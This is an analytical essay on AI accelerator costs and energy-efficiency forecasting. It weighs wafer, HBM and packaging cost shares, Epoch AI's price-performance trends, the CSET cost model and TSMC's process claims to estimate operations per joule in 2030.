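Milind Shah of Google presented a graph at the IEDM conference showing that the cost of 100 million transistors has been flat or rising since the 28-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. This conflicts with *Defying Moore*, which shows transistor costs halving from 12 to 3 nanometres. Extending the two trends to 2028 would lead to opposite conclusions about transistor costs, and TSMC's density claims don't show which is right.

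### The logic wafer's share of the price

Accelerator buyers are well protected from this disagreement because logic is a small part of what they pay for. Epoch AI estimated component costs for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Component | Share of cost, first quarter of 2024 | Share of cost, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic chips | 14% | 13% |
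| Other parts, such as power delivery | 15% | 10% |

The estimates are uncertain, but logic made up no more than 19% in late 2025, even with every cost set at the extreme that makes logic's share largest. Total spending on these components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

These are shares of the manufacturing cost, which is a small part of the selling price. Epoch AI puts the H200's components at $3,480, or 13% of a $26,000 price. If logic makes up 13% of the component cost, it accounts for less than 2% of the selling price. A 50% rise in the wafer price would then add about $230 to the cost of each accelerator, or less than 1% of its price.

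Memory prices matter much more. Component costs would rise by 63% if HBM prices doubled, compared with 13% if wafer prices doubled. CNAS reports that some prices for DRAM, the type of memory HBM is made from, rose by more than 600% in 2025. That figure doesn't apply to HBM, but HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories, and a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers to make.

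A better process can still lower the cost of computation by spreading these other costs over more operations. By TSMC's claims, a chip of the same size would do 1.39 times as much arithmetic on A14 as on N2. If A14 wafers cost 50% more than N2 wafers, the cost shares stay as they were in late 2025, and the chip keeps the same memory, total component costs would rise by 6%, but the cost per unit of peak speed would fall by 23%.

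But much AI work needs faster memory to benefit from faster arithmetic. If spending on memory also rises by 39%, the saving shrinks to 6%, even with the same optimistic assumption about the process. A large error in the wafer price matters little here, but a forecaster needs a good estimate of how much memory the next accelerator will have and what that memory will cost.

### Price-performance trends

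Epoch AI found that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. It calculated the price per chip by dividing the inflation-adjusted launch price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the rest of the server.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI is higher, at 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It covers 24 chips, gives more weight to those on which buyers spent more, and uses only the price of the accelerator. Epoch multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each number format, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not count as an improvement.

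Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A trend that ends just after such a jump could easily be too steep for a long forecast. Epoch's longer comparison gives the trend some support, since Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 37 times as cost-effective, which also works out at roughly 49% a year. But part of that gain came from adding matrix units, which the P100 lacked, and that part can't be repeated.

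The table gives performance per dollar for some of these chips, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Quarter | Price used | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Q4 2023 | Sale price | 0.65 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Q4 2023 | Sale price | 0.82 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Q4 2025 | Sale price | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Q4 2025 | Sale price | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | Q4 2025 | Sale price | 2.33 |
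| Amazon Trainium2 | Q4 2025 | Procurement cost | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | Q4 2025 | Procurement cost | 5.88 |

Process generations explain little of this pattern. The H100 is a process generation ahead of the A100, yet it offered only 1.26 times the performance per dollar when both were on sale in late 2023. Two years later, the GB300 offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of the H100, even though the two chips are in the same process family.

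Sellers' margins help explain why. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin as well. If Nvidia sold the H200 for the cost of its components, the chip's score would be about 7.5, higher than that of Google's TPU v6e. Nvidia's margin also has to cover research and software, so it isn't all profit. But a change in that margin could easily outweigh the effect of a whole process generation.

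The gain from the process itself is far below either of Epoch's trends. For a typical design, N3E offered 1.14 to 1.34 times as much computation per wafer dollar as N5. Volume production of the two processes started about three and a half years apart, so the gain is 4 to 9% a year, and it applies only to the wafer.

### Rental prices during the chip shortage

Many users rent accelerators instead of buying them. The rent for a particular chip should normally fall as newer chips offer more computation for the same money. But in May 2026, CNAS reported, based on data from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier. Nvidia began selling that chip widely in 2023, and people who rented it were now getting fewer operations per dollar.

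Epoch AI's 49% trend doesn't capture this, because it uses purchase prices and ends in 2025. Epoch still gave the same figure in November 2026.

The shortage also changed which part of the supply chain mattered most. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four large accelerator designers used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Logic wafers were relatively easy to get then, but by the spring of 2026 CNAS counted them among the tightest constraints. TSMC's 3-nanometre plants had been running near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, and its chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027.

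Rubin's move to 3 nanometres adds to the pressure, as Epoch AI notes. When wafers are this scarce, a denser process helps by letting TSMC produce more computing power from each one. If logic is the bottleneck, the added supply eventually lowers rents, even if each transistor costs as much as before. Denser logic does little for supply when memory is the bottleneck.

### The CSET cost model

Khan and Mann made the strongest case that a new process pays for itself. Their 2020 report, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, modelled the cost of making and running the same chip on processes from 90 to 5 nanometres. According to CSET's summary, costs and delays are at least ten times as great with older AI chips as with newer ones, largely because the older chips' transistors use more electricity.

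The hypothetical chip is based on Nvidia's P100, a 16-nanometre GPU with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm². In the model, the same area holds 90.7 billion transistors at 5 nanometres, according to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). Older processes need more silicon for the same number of transistors. The 5-nanometre version costs $426, including $238 for the foundry, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing.

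The foundry figures in the cost model come from TSMC. Khan and Mann's wafer and chip prices imply 71.4 chips per wafer at 5 nanometres and 40.1 at 7, a density gain of 1.78 times. This is close to TSMC's claim of about 1.8 for N5. Khan and Mann also list TSMC's speed and power claims from 90 to 5 nanometres, which show roughly steady gains. They list Samsung's claims separately, and in those the speed and power gains both declined from 14 to 5 nanometres. The cost model follows only TSMC's processes, so it avoids putting two firms on one scale, but its results don't necessarily apply to Samsung.

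#### Wafer prices in the model

Khan and Mann estimated wafer prices from TSMC's investment in its plants. For each process, they wrote off about a quarter of the remaining value of that investment in 2020, then multiplied the result by four to cover other costs and profit. This gives $9,346 for a 7-nanometre wafer and $16,988 for a 5-nanometre one.

The 5-nanometre wafer is 82% more expensive than the 7-nanometre wafer, although the investment behind it is only 17% higher. The rest of the difference comes from TSMC's 7-nanometre equipment having already lost part of its value by 2020. A forecaster who treated 82% as the lasting price increase from moving to a new process would therefore overstate it.

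Jones (2020) criticised this method in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. TSMC writes off equipment in equal amounts over five years and buildings over ten, so even a new plant loses less than 20% of its original value a year. Profit margins also differ, because foundries keep much of the saving once old equipment is fully written off. Jones concluded that the model's prices were too low at 90 nanometres and too high at 5. Jones's company sold a competing cost model, but the accounting objections don't depend on its private data.

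#### Testing the conclusion with lower gains

Khan and Mann's comparison spans much more than a single generation. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) puts the advantage of state-of-the-art chips, defined as 16 nanometres or smaller, at ten times or more over a three-year life. A forecaster of future processes needs a different figure, the advantage of one process within that group over the one before it.

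A simplified version of the model can test it. In this version, the 5-nanometre chip draws 300 watts for three years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so powering the chip costs about $630. Design and packaging cost $188 on every process. The first test uses the model's densities and TSMC's claims for power at equal speed. The second uses the average densities of Nvidia's P100, A100 and H100 and TSMC's claims for speed at equal power. In the second, older chips are slower, so the buyer needs more of them to do the same work.

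| Gains assumed | Process | Production | Electricity | Total | Relative to 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed density, equal speed | 16/12 nm | $519 | $2,000 | $2,519 | 2.4× |
| Claimed density, equal speed | 7 nm | $421 | $900 | $1,321 | 1.25× |
| Claimed density, equal speed | 5 nm | $426 | $630 | $1,056 | 1× |
| Product density, equal power | 16/12 nm | $776 | $942 | $1,718 | 1.5× |
| Product density, equal power | 7 nm | $558 | $725 | $1,283 | 1.09× |
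| Product density, equal power | 5 nm | $548 | $630 | $1,178 | 1× |

With lower gains, the newer process is still cheaper, but its advantage over 7 nanometres shrinks from 25% to 9%. If a 5-nanometre wafer cost only 17% more than a 7-nanometre one, in line with the investment behind them, that advantage would rise from 9% to about 22%. The true price difference in 2020 was probably between 17% and the larger figure used in the tests.

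The tenfold advantage over much older processes is less certain. TSMC went through eight steps from 90 to 5 nanometres. If each step had reduced power by 30% at equal speed, the same work would now need 17 times less electricity. If each had instead increased speed by 15% at equal power, it would need only 3 times less. Including production costs would increase the newer processes' advantage, since the old ones need far more silicon, but the electricity saving alone depends heavily on which claim is used.

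#### Electricity compared with the selling price

A larger problem with using the model today is that it values a chip at its production cost. Three years of electricity costs more than a chip that costs $426 to produce, so a more efficient process quickly pays for itself. An H100 running constantly at 700 watts would use about $1,470 of electricity over three years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, only 6% of a $26,000 purchase price. The 27% power reduction that TSMC claims for A14 would save about $400. Cooling and the rest of the server add to the electricity bill, but even if they doubled it, electricity would still be a small part of the cost.

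High chip prices have made older processes more economical than they would be under Khan and Mann's model. An operator who already owns an H100 pays less than 6 cents an hour to power it, so the chip is worth running as long as the income from renting it out covers power and the site's other costs. CNAS reports that Meta plans to keep some older data centers in service longer because it can't get new servers fast enough.

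Energy efficiency matters much more when a site has a fixed power supply. CNAS describes power for data centers as the most common constraint on AI's growth in 2024 and 2025. If A14's full equal-speed gain applied to all of a site's power use, the same supply would support 1.37 times as much computation. The extra computation could be worth far more than the electricity the gain would otherwise save, but the operator would have to buy more chips to get it.

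## Forecasting with foundry claims, product trends, or both

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 wants to know how many operations per joule leading accelerators will deliver in late 2030. Multiplying TSMC's claims together gives a gain of 1.3 or 2.0 times, depending on how designers use the new processes. Extending the trend of past products gives 3.2 to 3.8 times. A combined model, which estimates process and design separately, gives about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3.1.

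| Method | Calculation | Gain over four years | Trillion FP16 operations per joule in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, equal power | 1.15 × 1.16 | 1.3× | 2.7 |
| Claims, equal speed | 1 ÷ (0.70 × 0.73) | 2.0× | 3.9 |
| Trend of AI supercomputers | 1.34⁴ | 3.2× | 6.4 |
| Trend of leading chips | 1.40⁴ | 3.8× | 7.7 |
| Combined model | 1.32 × 1.5 | 2.0× | 4.0 |

### Assumptions behind the forecast

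- **Number format:** dense FP16 throughout, because both product trends use 16-bit arithmetic.
- **Starting point:** Nvidia's Rubin, at about 2 trillion operations per joule. The true value is 1.7 to 2.2, depending on the power setting.
- **Power:** the accelerator's rated power at peak speed. The supercomputer trend also includes the rest of the data center.
- **Process:** the step from N3E through N2 to A14, or to another process about as good.

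The starting point matters because Rubin's two power settings differ by 28%, almost as much as the gain from two process generations at equal power.

The assumption about the process depends on how long accelerators take to adopt a new one. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have usually followed two to three years after volume production began:

| Process | Volume production | Nvidia accelerator | Delay |
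|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | A100, 2020 | About 2 years |
| N5 family | First half of 2020 | H100, 2022–2023 | 2–3 years |
| 3 nm (N3E) | Q4 2023 | Rubin, 2026 | Almost 3 years |
| A16 | 2027 | Feynman, 2028 (reported) | About 1 year |

The last row comes from HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Feynman GPUs May Use TSMC's Advanced A16 Chip Node*, which relays a Taiwanese newspaper report that Nvidia will be A16's first customer. If so, the delay will soon get much shorter.

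TSMC plans volume production of A14 for 2028, so with the usual delay the first accelerators on it would appear in 2030 or 2031, barely in time for the forecast. Using A16 instead would give almost the same forecast. TSMC claims about 18% more speed for N2P than for N3E, and another 8–10% for A16, for a combined gain of 1.27–1.30× at equal power. At equal speed, the efficiency gain is about 1.9×.

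### Chained claims

Foundry claims have a big advantage over a fitted trend because they contain information about the future. TSMC's engineers already know that A14 is a full new generation and that A13 is only a small shrink of it, which a trend fitted to past products couldn't show.

TSMC has also described its own pace fairly well. In February 2021 its chairman, Mark Liu, said that progress was not slowing and that speed, power and density were all on the trend of the previous five generations, according to Semiconductor Digest. Nenni (2021), in *TSMC ISSCC 2021 Keynote Discussion*, reports that Liu expected transistors to keep gaining 20–30% in energy efficiency per generation. TSMC's later claims for N2 and A14 fit his forecast, since 20–30% lies between their equal-power gains of 15–16% and their equal-speed gains of 37–43%. Two generations at Liu's rate would improve efficiency by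 1.4 to 1.7 times.

The method's weakness is that it leaves out design. A forecast of 1.3 times is right only if designers add nothing in four years. The last six years contain examples of both outcomes:

| Period | Actual gain in FP16 | Claims, equal power | Claims, equal speed | Trend of 34–40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) to B200 (2024) | 2.8× | 1.15× | 1.43× | 3.2–3.8× |
| H100 (2022) to Rubin (2026) | 1.2–1.6× | 1.18× | 1.52× | 3.2–3.8× |

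From 2020 to 2024 the trend was much closer, and from 2022 to 2026 the claims were. The table makes both methods look more accurate than they would be in a real forecast, because it uses the processes Nvidia actually chose, which nobody knew in advance, and the trends were partly fitted to these same chips.

### Product trends

A product trend reflects everything that affected the efficiency of past accelerators, including better circuits, larger matrix units and processes that fell short of foundry claims. The forecaster doesn't have to understand these factors and only has to assume that efficiency will keep improving at the same rate.

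The rate is an average of uneven steps, though, so the forecast depends on which chip it starts from. Growing B200's 2.2 trillion operations per joule by 40% a year from 2024 gives 16.6 trillion in 2030. Starting from Rubin in 2026 at the same rate gives 7.7 trillion in 2030, less than half as much.

Recent chips have fallen behind the trend in FP16. In October 2024, Epoch AI listed Meta's MTIA accelerator as the most efficient, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule. If efficiency kept to the trend of 40% a year, the best chip of late 2026 would reach about 4.1 trillion, but Rubin reaches roughly half that. Rubin is only one company's chip, so it can't refute a trend for the whole industry, but it is still relevant evidence.

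Efficiency has grown faster in FP8 than in FP16. SemiAnalysis found that dense FP8 operations per watt rose by about 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and nearly 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, as summarised in gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026). Together, these gains amount to a 2.7-fold increase in four years, or 28% a year. Nvidia focused on the formats that AI developers now use most, so an FP16 forecast may understate their gains.

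Comparing chips across different number formats causes the opposite error. Dally's thousandfold gain over ten years, which NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* also cites, implies a 16-fold gain over four years if the rate continues. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) objects that such comparisons count the switch to narrower number formats as progress, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement.

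Forecasts of electricity demand depend heavily on which trend is used. If AI supercomputers keep growing as they have and keep gaining 34% a year in efficiency, the leading one in June 2030 will contain 2 million chips and need about 9 gigawatts. If efficiency doubles only every four years from March 2025, the same computing power will need about 17 gigawatts. If efficiency improves only by the equal-power process gain, it will need about 29 gigawatts.

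Chip designers also make forecasts. AMD has a 2030 target for the efficiency of its server racks, measured against 2024. AMD's progress report for 2026 combines measurements with modelled estimates where final performance data were missing, according to DataCenterNews, so it is not yet a reliable test of the target.

### TSMC's energy-efficient performance

TSMC has also published a long-range forecast that is far more optimistic than its process claims. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article *One trillion transistors GPU is coming*, Liu and Wong (2024) expect "energy-efficient performance" to keep tripling every two years. Wong is TSMC's chief scientist. Over four years, that is a factor of 9.

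This measure is easy to mistake for operations per joule. Bits&Chips' *Chip shrinking in the era of system scaling* defines it as the number of operations a chip performs per second, divided by the energy each operation takes:

energy-efficient performance = operations per second ÷ joules per operation = speed × operations per joule

A chip that becomes twice as fast and twice as efficient therefore scores four times as high. Putting two identical chips in one package doubles the score, even though each operation uses as much energy as before.

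Liu and Wong's stated rate is about right for Nvidia's GPUs from A100 to Rubin. Over those six years, peak FP16 speed rose 12.8 times and operations per joule rose 2.2 to 2.8 times. The product of the two rose 28 to 36 times, or 3.0 to 3.3 times every two years. But on a log scale, roughly three quarters of that growth came from speed, which Nvidia increased partly by adding a second die and using much more power. If efficiency supplies the remaining quarter again, a ninefold rise in the product would include a gain of only 1.7 to 1.9 times in operations per joule.

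The process claims give a much lower rate. Multiplied from N7 to A14, they come to 1.81 times the speed at equal power, or 4.2 times the efficiency at equal speed. The speed gain improves both parts of the measure, so it counts as 1.81² ≈ 3.3. Over ten years, a gain of 3.3 or 4.2 times is about 1.3 times every two years. Liu and Wong expect the rest to come from circuit design, system architecture and, above all, advanced packaging, so their forecast doesn't contradict the process claims.

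The measure hardly depends on how a designer uses a process. For A14, the equal-power claim gives 1.16² ≈ 1.35 and the equal-speed claim gives 1.37. A foundry could remove most of the ambiguity in its claims by publishing this figure for each process, but a forecaster would still have to guess how designers will divide the gain between speed and efficiency.

The historical rate is less settled than the 2024 article suggests. According to Bits&Chips, Liu said in 2021 that the industry had achieved about 2 times every two years over the previous 15 years, and showed a slide extending that trend to 2040. The 2024 article gives a rate of 3 times every two years for the past 15 years. Over 15 years, these rates compound to improvements of about 180 times and 3,800 times. Liu and Wong refer to server GPUs, while the earlier statement was about the industry in general, which may explain some of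 the difference. Forecasters should still be wary of extending the trend, since its reported historical rate changed this much in three years.

Their other prediction, a GPU with more than a trillion transistors within ten years, seems very likely to come true. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two large dies, and TSMC plans to start production in 2028 of packages that fit about ten large compute dies. Ten dies as dense as Rubin's would hold 1.7 trillion transistors even if the process didn't improve. But such a package would need a huge amount of power, so transistor count is a poor measure of efficiency.

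### Epoch AI's 2022 model

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, is the most explicit attempt to forecast GPUs from the size of their transistors. It predicts peak FP32 speed, without matrix units, and doesn't cover energy. Epoch fitted this equation to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

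Epoch started with 21 features and kept two, the number of cores and process size, because the others added little accuracy and were strongly correlated with one another. Cores are the small arithmetic units that do ordinary, non-matrix calculations. The number of cores had been doubling every 2.7 years and process size had been halving every 4.8 years, and Epoch extended both trends.

The model also includes two limits. The first is the size at which transistors stop shrinking, which Epoch drew from a probability distribution with a hard floor near 0.7 nanometres. Designers can then keep adding cores by using fewer transistors for each, until they reach the second limit, a minimum number of transistors per core. Across 1,000 runs with different limits, the median dates were about 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Top GPUs would double in speed every 2.69 years and then level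 off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second.

The equation has held up reasonably well. The H100 has 16,896 cores and is made on a process marketed as 4 nanometres. For those values the equation gives 52 trillion operations per second, while the chip reaches about 66 trillion.

FP32 speed has grown more slowly than the model predicted. If Rubin's multiprocessors do as much FP32 work per cycle as H100's, Rubin reaches roughly 140 trillion operations per second, or 2.1 times H100's speed after four years, while the model's doubling time implies 2.8 times. Rubin also needs two large dies to reach that speed, and each provides only about 70 trillion, hardly more than H100's single die. Nvidia used its new transistors mostly for matrix units and narrow formats, which the model excludes, and the FP32 speed it forecasts no longer matters much to AI.

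Rubin has nevertheless passed the bottom of the predicted plateau, and TSMC has announced processes through 2029. A more basic problem is that the plateau dates depend on treating process names as lengths. A14, read literally, is a 1.4-nanometre process, which is below the median limit of 1.5 nanometres in Epoch's distribution, so the model would probably put the end of miniaturization in 2028. Epoch AI knew that process size was not a real dimension, but used it because it had closely followed the smallest dimension of transistors. This was reasonable for data ending in 2021, but process size is a poor basis for a physical limit.

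One part of the model offers unexpected support for foundry claims. With the number of cores held constant, the equation gives the speed gain from a smaller process alone:

| Step | Epoch's equation | TSMC's speed claim at equal power |
|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 1.14× | 1.15× |
| N5 to N3E | 1.22× | 1.18× |
| N3E to N2 | 1.17× | 1.15× |
| N2 to A14 | 1.15× | 1.16× |

The match is partly luck. The equation doesn't hold power constant, and Epoch warns against interpreting its coefficients as causal because the number of cores and process size are correlated. But the equation is based on nearly 2,000 products rather than a foundry's test circuit, and the equal-speed claims would not have matched it.

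Epoch AI's simpler forecast from the same year did better. *Trends in GPU price performance* found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning, which is growth of 40% a year. Epoch's later estimates of 30% and 49% a year are on either side of that rate.

### A process term and a design term

The combined model multiplies two estimates:

gain in operations per joule = (claimed process gain)ᵏ × design gain

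Here k is the share of the claimed gain, on a log scale, that past accelerators achieved. If k is 1, the claims need no discount. If k is 0.5, a claimed gain of 1.33x is discounted to 1.15x.

Only four cases provide even a rough value for k:

| Accelerator | Expected from claims | Estimated process gain | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Vega, 14 nm to N7 | 1.30× | 1.20× | 0.69 |
| Google TPU v3 to v4 | About 1.8× | 1.5–1.7× | About 0.8 |
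| Nvidia A100 to H100 | 1.15× | About 1.2× | 1.30 |
| Nvidia Blackwell to Rubin | 1.18× | About 1.2× | 1.10 |

The average is 0.97, so equal-power claims seem to need almost no discount, despite the industry's reputation for optimism. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* quotes the supercomputing expert Marc Snir as saying that the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap had been too optimistic for a decade. But that roadmap covered manufacturing advances that no one had yet developed, whereas a foundry usually announces a process only a few years before selling it.

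An average of four cases is very uncertain, and the error range has to reflect that. If the values of k follow a normal distribution, the standard formula for predicting one more value is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of cases, s is their standard deviation and t allows for the small sample. With n = 4, s = 0.28 and t = 2.35 for a 90% range, k lies between 0.24 and 1.71. The step from N3E to A14 then gives a process gain of 1.32, with a range of 1.07 to 1.64. This applies one value of k to both generations, since a forecaster has no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

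Even this range may be too narrow. One of the four values comes from AMD, which changed foundries, and the other three depend on rough estimates of how much process and design each contributed.

The design term is harder to estimate. Blackwell gained about 1.5 times in FP16, almost none of it from the process, while Rubin gained nothing from design in that format. From A100 to Rubin, design growth was 8 to 13% a year after removing the equal-power process claims, or 1.4 to 1.6 times in four years. One more Blackwell-sized step (1.5 times) therefore seems a fair central estimate, with a range from no such step (1.0) to two (2.25).

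Multiplying the central estimates gives 1.32 × 1.5 ≈ 2.0. If the errors in the two terms are independent, the combined range is 1.3 to 3.1. Most of that uncertainty comes from design, so even a perfectly accurate process claim would barely narrow the range.

The same method gives mixed results for the two earlier periods. For 2022 to 2026, it predicts a gain of 1.8 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.7, and the actual gain of 1.2 to 1.6 times is within that range. For 2020 to 2024, it predicts 1.7 times, but the actual gain was 2.8 times, above the range's upper end of 2.6. The model missed this gain even though chips from these same periods helped to set its values.

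The forecast is higher for FP8. Dividing the 2.7-fold gain between H100 and Rubin by the claimed process gain of 1.18 leaves a 2.3-fold gain from design. If designers repeat that by 2030, the total gain would be about 3.0-fold, close to the product trends. To do so, they would have to find improvements as large as those from doubling the matrix units twice.

#### When narrower formats run out

The combined model is most useful for testing whether a trend can continue. Rated efficiency rose almost 20-fold in six years, from A100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4. Extending that trend to 2030 gives another factor of about 7. But the number format shrank from 16 bits to 4 over those six years, and at the same pace it would have to shrink to about 1.6 bits by 2030. If the format stays at FP4, the rest of the trend gives a factor of a little under 3. A forecaster who expects one more halving, to 2 bits,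 can add a factor of 2 explicitly and judge whether AI models will still work at that precision.

Physical limits are unlikely to matter by 2030. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, sum the energy needed to switch transistors and the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They estimate a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving before it reaches about 200 times that of the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If efficiency grows 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes almost 16 years. The 200-fold estimate is very rough because it starts from 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits.

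Some design gains don't appear in peak operations per joule. TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* claims 1.5 to 2 times better energy efficiency from using its logic processes for the bottom chip in a memory stack, and 5 to 10 times better power efficiency from optical links built into the package. These savings apply to moving data, so a forecaster of real workloads should give them a separate term, weighted by data movement's share of energy use, rather than multiply them into the figures above.

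### Schedule risk

A process that arrives after the deadline contributes nothing to the forecast, however good it is. For late 2030, three outcomes are plausible:

| Best process in accelerators by late 2030 | Gain over N3E, equal power | Gain over N3E, equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| N2P | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| A16 or A14 | 1.3× | 1.9–2.0× |
| A12 | 1.5× | 2.6× |

TSMC has given no figures for A12, so the last row uses Tom's Hardware's expectation that A12 will improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. TSMC plans to start producing A12 in 2029. An accelerator could use it by late 2030 if Nvidia repeats the one-year delay reported for Feynman, but not if the delay returns to two or three years.

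Revisions to the claims change the forecast much less than missing a process does. In mid-2026, TweakTown's *TSMC says energy efficiency has overtaken raw performance as the top priority* gave A14's targets as 20% better performance and 30% lower power, instead of the 16% and 27% used here. Substituting these targets raises the forecast by 3 to 4%, whereas missing A12 by a few months lowers the equal-power forecast by 14% and the equal-speed forecast by more than a quarter.

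TSMC says A16 slipped to 2027 because of its customers' schedules. A foundry's date is therefore the earliest possible one, and forecasters also have to predict what customers will do.

In early 2021, Liu described development of the 3-nanometre generation as on schedule, and Nenni expected high-volume manufacturing in the second half of 2022. A forecaster who assumed that products follow two years later, as A100 did, would have expected a 3-nanometre accelerator from Nvidia in late 2024. Nvidia's new chip that year, B200, stayed in the N5 family, and the 3-nanometre Rubin followed in 2026, two years later than forecast. Even so, B200 was 1.56 times as efficient as H100, a larger gain than TSMC's claims for the 3-nanometre process implied.
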